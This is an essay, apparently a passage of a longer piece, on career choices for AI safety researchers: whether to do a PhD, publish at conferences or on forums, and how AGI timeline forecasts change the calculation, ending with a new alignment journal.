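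In a forum discussion about government grants for AI safety, one commenter distinguished two complaints about academia. The stronger is that people who insist on valuable research lose funding and tenure to people who don't, and eventually leave. The weaker is that academia distributes money and attention by a process only loosely connected to good research, so some people do valuable work but many don't. The commenter thought critics overplayed the stronger complaint but considered the weaker one a serious problem. CHAI's record fits the weaker complaint better, since MIT hired Dylan Hadfield-Menell after he presented himself as an alignment researcher.

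Researchers who leave universities face other pressures. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most feedback from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the process "shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is one anonymous account, but critics of conference review describe the same effect, with researchers avoiding projects they expect someone else to block.

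Gleave and colleagues note that managers at company laboratories often set the research agenda, and that safety nonprofits often already have one when a new researcher arrives. They think independent researchers escape the bad incentives of both industry and academia, but usually work without a mentor.

Others also see career incentives on the forums. In September 2022, after about a year as a professor at Cambridge, Krueger wrote that the forums had no established standards of rigour. He had heard that trends, personality and celebrity therefore had too much influence on which research people valued. A commenter added that the field was growing fast and that people could gain status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. The commenter expected such people to invent terminology, use impressive mathematics that gives no useful result, and seek insiders' approval, but thought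 that most people in the field cared too much about its aims to publish only for their careers.

That restraint may be weakening. Miller writes in *Joseph Miller's Shortform* that many people, including people with very little interest in safety, now treat safety fellowships as a route to prestigious AI jobs. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Its applicants may soon face much the same pressure as doctoral students to build a record.

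### What doctoral training teaches

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the harshest criticism of the PhD in the comments on Gleave's post. He wrote that many programmes teach bad methods of doing research and drawing conclusions, and sometimes give students incentives to commit fraud. He said students also learn to write in a way that sounds clever and obscures their meaning, and to treat ideas as property. He accepted that many programmes avoid these problems, but he thought almost any other job would prepare a student for research better than a PhD under an advisor who did not do clear, honest work.

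Gleave sympathised with much of this and agreed that some laboratories tolerate fraud or results nobody can reproduce, but he disagreed about the alternative. He replied that even without an excellent advisor, a PhD drills students in simple habits: comparing a method with a baseline, running an experiment with several random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. He often found these habits missing from the work of people in AI safety who had neither done a PhD nor been closely supervised by an experienced researcher.

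These habits matter because training usually starts from random numbers, so the same method gives a different score each time. Suppose the baseline scores 65, and a new method scores 74, 61, 66, 70 and 64 in five runs with different random seeds. A researcher who stopped after the first run would report a gain of nine points. The five runs average 67, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61 to 73, so the new method may be no better than the baseline.

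These habits make an experiment more reliable, but they don't help anyone choose an important question, and they don't address Habryka's complaint about obscure writing. Gleave also said that most people he had seen study under flawed advisors became fine researchers, but he acknowledged that universities may have selected people who would have done well anyway.

Companies can teach research too. Commenters on the post reported that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates, and one OpenAI employee without an undergraduate degree described getting regular mentorship there. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a doctorate, points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These cases show that a PhD is not necessary, but they come from people who succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the average person who skips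 one.

A better test, proposed in another forum post, would randomly assign people who are undecided about a PhD offer to accept or decline it. The post's guess is that a PhD has about a 20% chance of improving a person's judgement about research, or 70% with a good and available advisor. Without such a trial, neither Habryka nor Gleave can separate the effect of the training from the effect of selection.

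### Whether review makes research clearer

Supporters of peer review value it partly for the discipline it imposes on researchers. PabloAMC argued that writing papers forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and brings useful feedback. Krueger thought that researchers could bring even unusual subjects into academia if they studied them rigorously, and that rigour makes it easier to tell whether they are making progress.

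In the discussion of his first year, Krueger said that forum writers had long endorsed arguments that depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". He thought that many of these arguments contained something important and that technical work could rescue them, but machine learning researchers noticed the unstated assumptions and stopped listening. People who argue about whether a system is "optimising" can also talk past each other until someone supplies a definition or an experiment.

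One reply was that a rigorous field's progress is easier to see than the drawbacks of its rigour, since nobody can point to the ideas its members never pursued because they couldn't yet make them precise. The commenter preferred clarity as a standard for the forums and saw rigour as a common way to achieve it. Under one compromise, which never went beyond a suggestion in the comment thread, researchers would have to make half of their publications rigorous but could speculate in the rest.

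Another participant had often been told that certain subjects were unpublishable, but had rarely found this to be true. Unusual papers needed more explanation and justification, which the participant considered worthwhile in itself. They also thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work and too keen on new algorithms. Their rule of thumb was that a highly novel idea can start out rough, because its author mainly wants to learn whether it is promising. They thought someone should formalise the question or run an experiment once a large literature exists and people keep misunderstanding one another.

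Under this rule, speculative and rigorous work belong to different stages of the same research. The off-switch game developed this way. But a student has to publish during both stages, and conferences mostly reward the later one. Because reviewers' decisions are so noisy, the benefit comes mainly from preparing a paper for critical readers.

### Readers outside the alignment community

Krueger chose academia mainly for the influence he could have on other people. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), where "x-risk" means existential risk, he estimated that a professor can train about ten researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. He also expected professors to be more effective advocates, because many academics distrust employees of large technology companies and those companies don't support many forms of outspoken advocacy.

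Krueger expected the difference to compound as new researchers trained others. The first ten students would train 100 more if they all became professors, but only four of the 18 former CHAI students in the earlier table did. At that rate, ten students would produce about 2.2 professors, who would train about 22 people. Three company researchers who each trained three others would add nine. The academic route would still train more people, but by a much smaller margin. Krueger's original estimates are guesses.

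A commenter summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* expected the field to grow more through good research that opened up problems for others to work on. They thought students could get general mentorship from ordinary PhD programmes and that early research might matter more than later research, but they found the argument about advocacy persuasive.

Krueger returned to the subject in a 2023 forum post, *Publish or perish*. According to Transformer, he reported that alignment researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing at machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

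In the discussion that followed, one commenter doubted that more people should try to publish at conferences, since academics such as Krueger and the researchers at CHAI were already explaining alignment to the machine learning community. For some other projects, the commenter argued, preparing a conference paper could halve the time left for solving problems and telling alignment researchers about them, and the harm could be greater if it changed which question the project studied. The commenter thought a blog post without alignment jargon would be about as likely to reach machine learning researchers and would take far less time.

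A researcher who wrote for both forums and journals disagreed, saying that many forum posts were too unclear for outsiders and that reviewers would quickly reject some for repeating work their authors had never read. The researcher also worried that people who never wrote a reviewed paper would never learn how, and so couldn't judge the tradeoff. Transformer reports that natural language processing researchers similarly complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream venues.

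The venue seems to matter to some readers, such as the DeepMind staff who reportedly took Alex Turner's NeurIPS paper more seriously than an essay. But Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. Acceptance may therefore add more to a paper's credibility than to its audience, at least if the paper is already attracting attention.

Transformer also argues that peer review and credentials earn scientists public trust, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. Pew asked about scientists in general, so the survey doesn't show that a NeurIPS acceptance would make anyone trust a claim about AI risk. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of the field the article criticises.

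### How soon the research is needed

Researchers could settle many of these disagreements with evidence. They could test whether doctoral training improves research, count how often forum posts repeat published work, or compare how many machine learning researchers read a paper with how many read a blog post. But people who agreed on these facts might still make different choices because they expect AGI at different times.

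Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

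Posting a preprint removes most of the delay that bothers Hobbhahn, but not the work that Hilton described, since researchers still have to write the paper, answer reviewers and revise. Someone with a two-year forecast could reasonably post the preprint and skip the conference.

Forecasts matter even more to the decision to start a doctorate. Gleave and colleagues estimate that people typically take around five years to learn to lead their own research. They consider this training unattractive for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better for someone who expects it in ten years and would have about five left for research. A commenter objected that someone who thinks there is an even chance of AGI within ten years must also allow for its arrival next year.

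Another commenter replied that research need not be useful in every future. A PhD that tripled the value of someone's research might be worth doing even if it halved the time they had left for that research. The threefold gain is only an illustration.

Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, that alignment research is useless once it arrives, and that a PhD takes five years. Let H be the number of years within which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The chance that it has not arrived by the end of the PhD is 2^(−5/H). If research during the PhD has no value, later research must be 2^(5/H) times as valuable as it would have been without the PhD to make up for the delay. If research during the PhD is worth half as much as the work the person would otherwise have done, later research must be (1 + 2^(5/H))/2 times as valuable.

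| Years until a 50% chance of AGI | Gain needed if PhD research has no value | Gain needed if it is worth half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

Even a modest improvement justifies the PhD under a ten-year forecast, but a threefold gain is not enough in either column under a two-year forecast. The disagreement between Gleave and his critics about what a PhD teaches therefore matters most for forecasts in between. The model leaves out two considerations that people raised on opposite sides: early research may be worth more than later research, and a professor can train other people.

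Krueger applied similar reasoning to academic jobs in 2021. He thought academia was clearly the better choice if AGI was at least five to ten years away, so a person would need to be quite confident of a very short timeline to prefer industry. He agreed with a reader that this assumed starting a tenure-track job immediately, and that 10 to 15 years was a better figure for someone starting a PhD. People who accept that reasoning but now expect AGI sooner would prefer industry.

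Another of Krueger's reasons for planning around longer timelines was that the field might have little chance of success, whatever anyone did, if AGI came very soon. He thought researchers should therefore put more effort into futures where they could still make a difference. A commenter on his later post argued instead that one person's work would matter far more if AGI came early, because fewer others would have contributed. If the field kept growing at its current pace, the commenter reasoned, the total effort put into alignment over 20 years might be almost 1,000 times the total over five.

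This commenter estimated that research becomes about ten times less valuable for each decade of delay, after allowing for the possibility that longer timelines make success easier. Another reader guessed three to five times. A five-year delay would divide the value of research by about 3.2 on the first estimate, cancelling a threefold gain from a PhD, or by between 1.7 and 2.2 on the second. These are rough guesses, but they show that people with the same forecast can still disagree about which future to prepare for.

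### Proposed remedies

Donors could weaken the pressure by funding doctoral students and judging the results themselves, instead of leaving that to an academic body. CHAI, which was funded mainly by gifts, has come close to this. The gifts gave its students freedom to study alignment, but the students still had reasons to publish because they had to satisfy committees and find jobs.

Larger sums are now available. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, including universities and individual researchers. The terms of a grant could affect what research it supports. Byrnes suspected that a university given money for a professorship in AGI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" to their CVs. He preferred to fund a specific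 project by a specific professor.

Donors also have preferences. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks blamed the popularity of one kind of interpretability research partly on the opinions of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. A student judged by donors might therefore swap one set of fashionable questions for another. A commenter on *Publish or perish* drew the opposite lesson from Krueger's argument and suggested that funders make grants conditional on producing work that outsiders can follow. Another reader was uncomfortable with using money this way.

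A student can also choose an advisor who shares their interest in AI safety. Gleave recommends asking how interested a potential advisor is in safety, how good a mentor they are, and how freely their students choose projects. Gleave was happy with the freedom he had, but Turner, who changed advisors to work on safety, later regretted his choice of projects. A sympathetic advisor can let a student pursue an important question, but the student may still fail to recognise one.

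Suitable advisors may also be scarce. One commenter on Gleave's post complained that academics willing to supervise AI safety students kept leaving for industry. Krueger was happy as a professor and had no shortage of money, but a university policy normally limited him to eight PhD students. MATS offers mentorship outside universities, often weekly, but for much less time than a PhD. After studying among people who did not understand his concerns, Krueger had advised prospective students to coordinate so that several ended up in the same place.

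*An Alignment Journal* announces the newest remedy, a journal offering rapid peer review for foundational alignment research that existing venues serve poorly. The organisers plan to pay reviewers and credit them for their reviews, have them write an abstract summarising the paper's contribution, and automate some of the work. These features address complaints about academic review, where reviewers usually work unpaid, and about forums, where a post may never get an expert's attention.

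In a later post on the journal's policies, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, its organisers say workshops aren't enough because they do little for authors' careers, filter papers poorly and are expensive to attend. The organisers therefore accept that researchers need credentials and want to offer one for work that doesn't fit ML conferences well.

The journal has two managing editors and a senior editorial board, which had eight editors at launch, according to *The Alignment Journal*. One of the organisers wrote in comments on the announcement that they had enough funding for the first year. The journal is too new to show whether its reviews are better or whether departments will count its papers. Authors could get faster and more expert comments even if no hiring committee has heard of it. But submitting to NeurIPS is still less risky for a student who will be looking for an academic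 job in two years.
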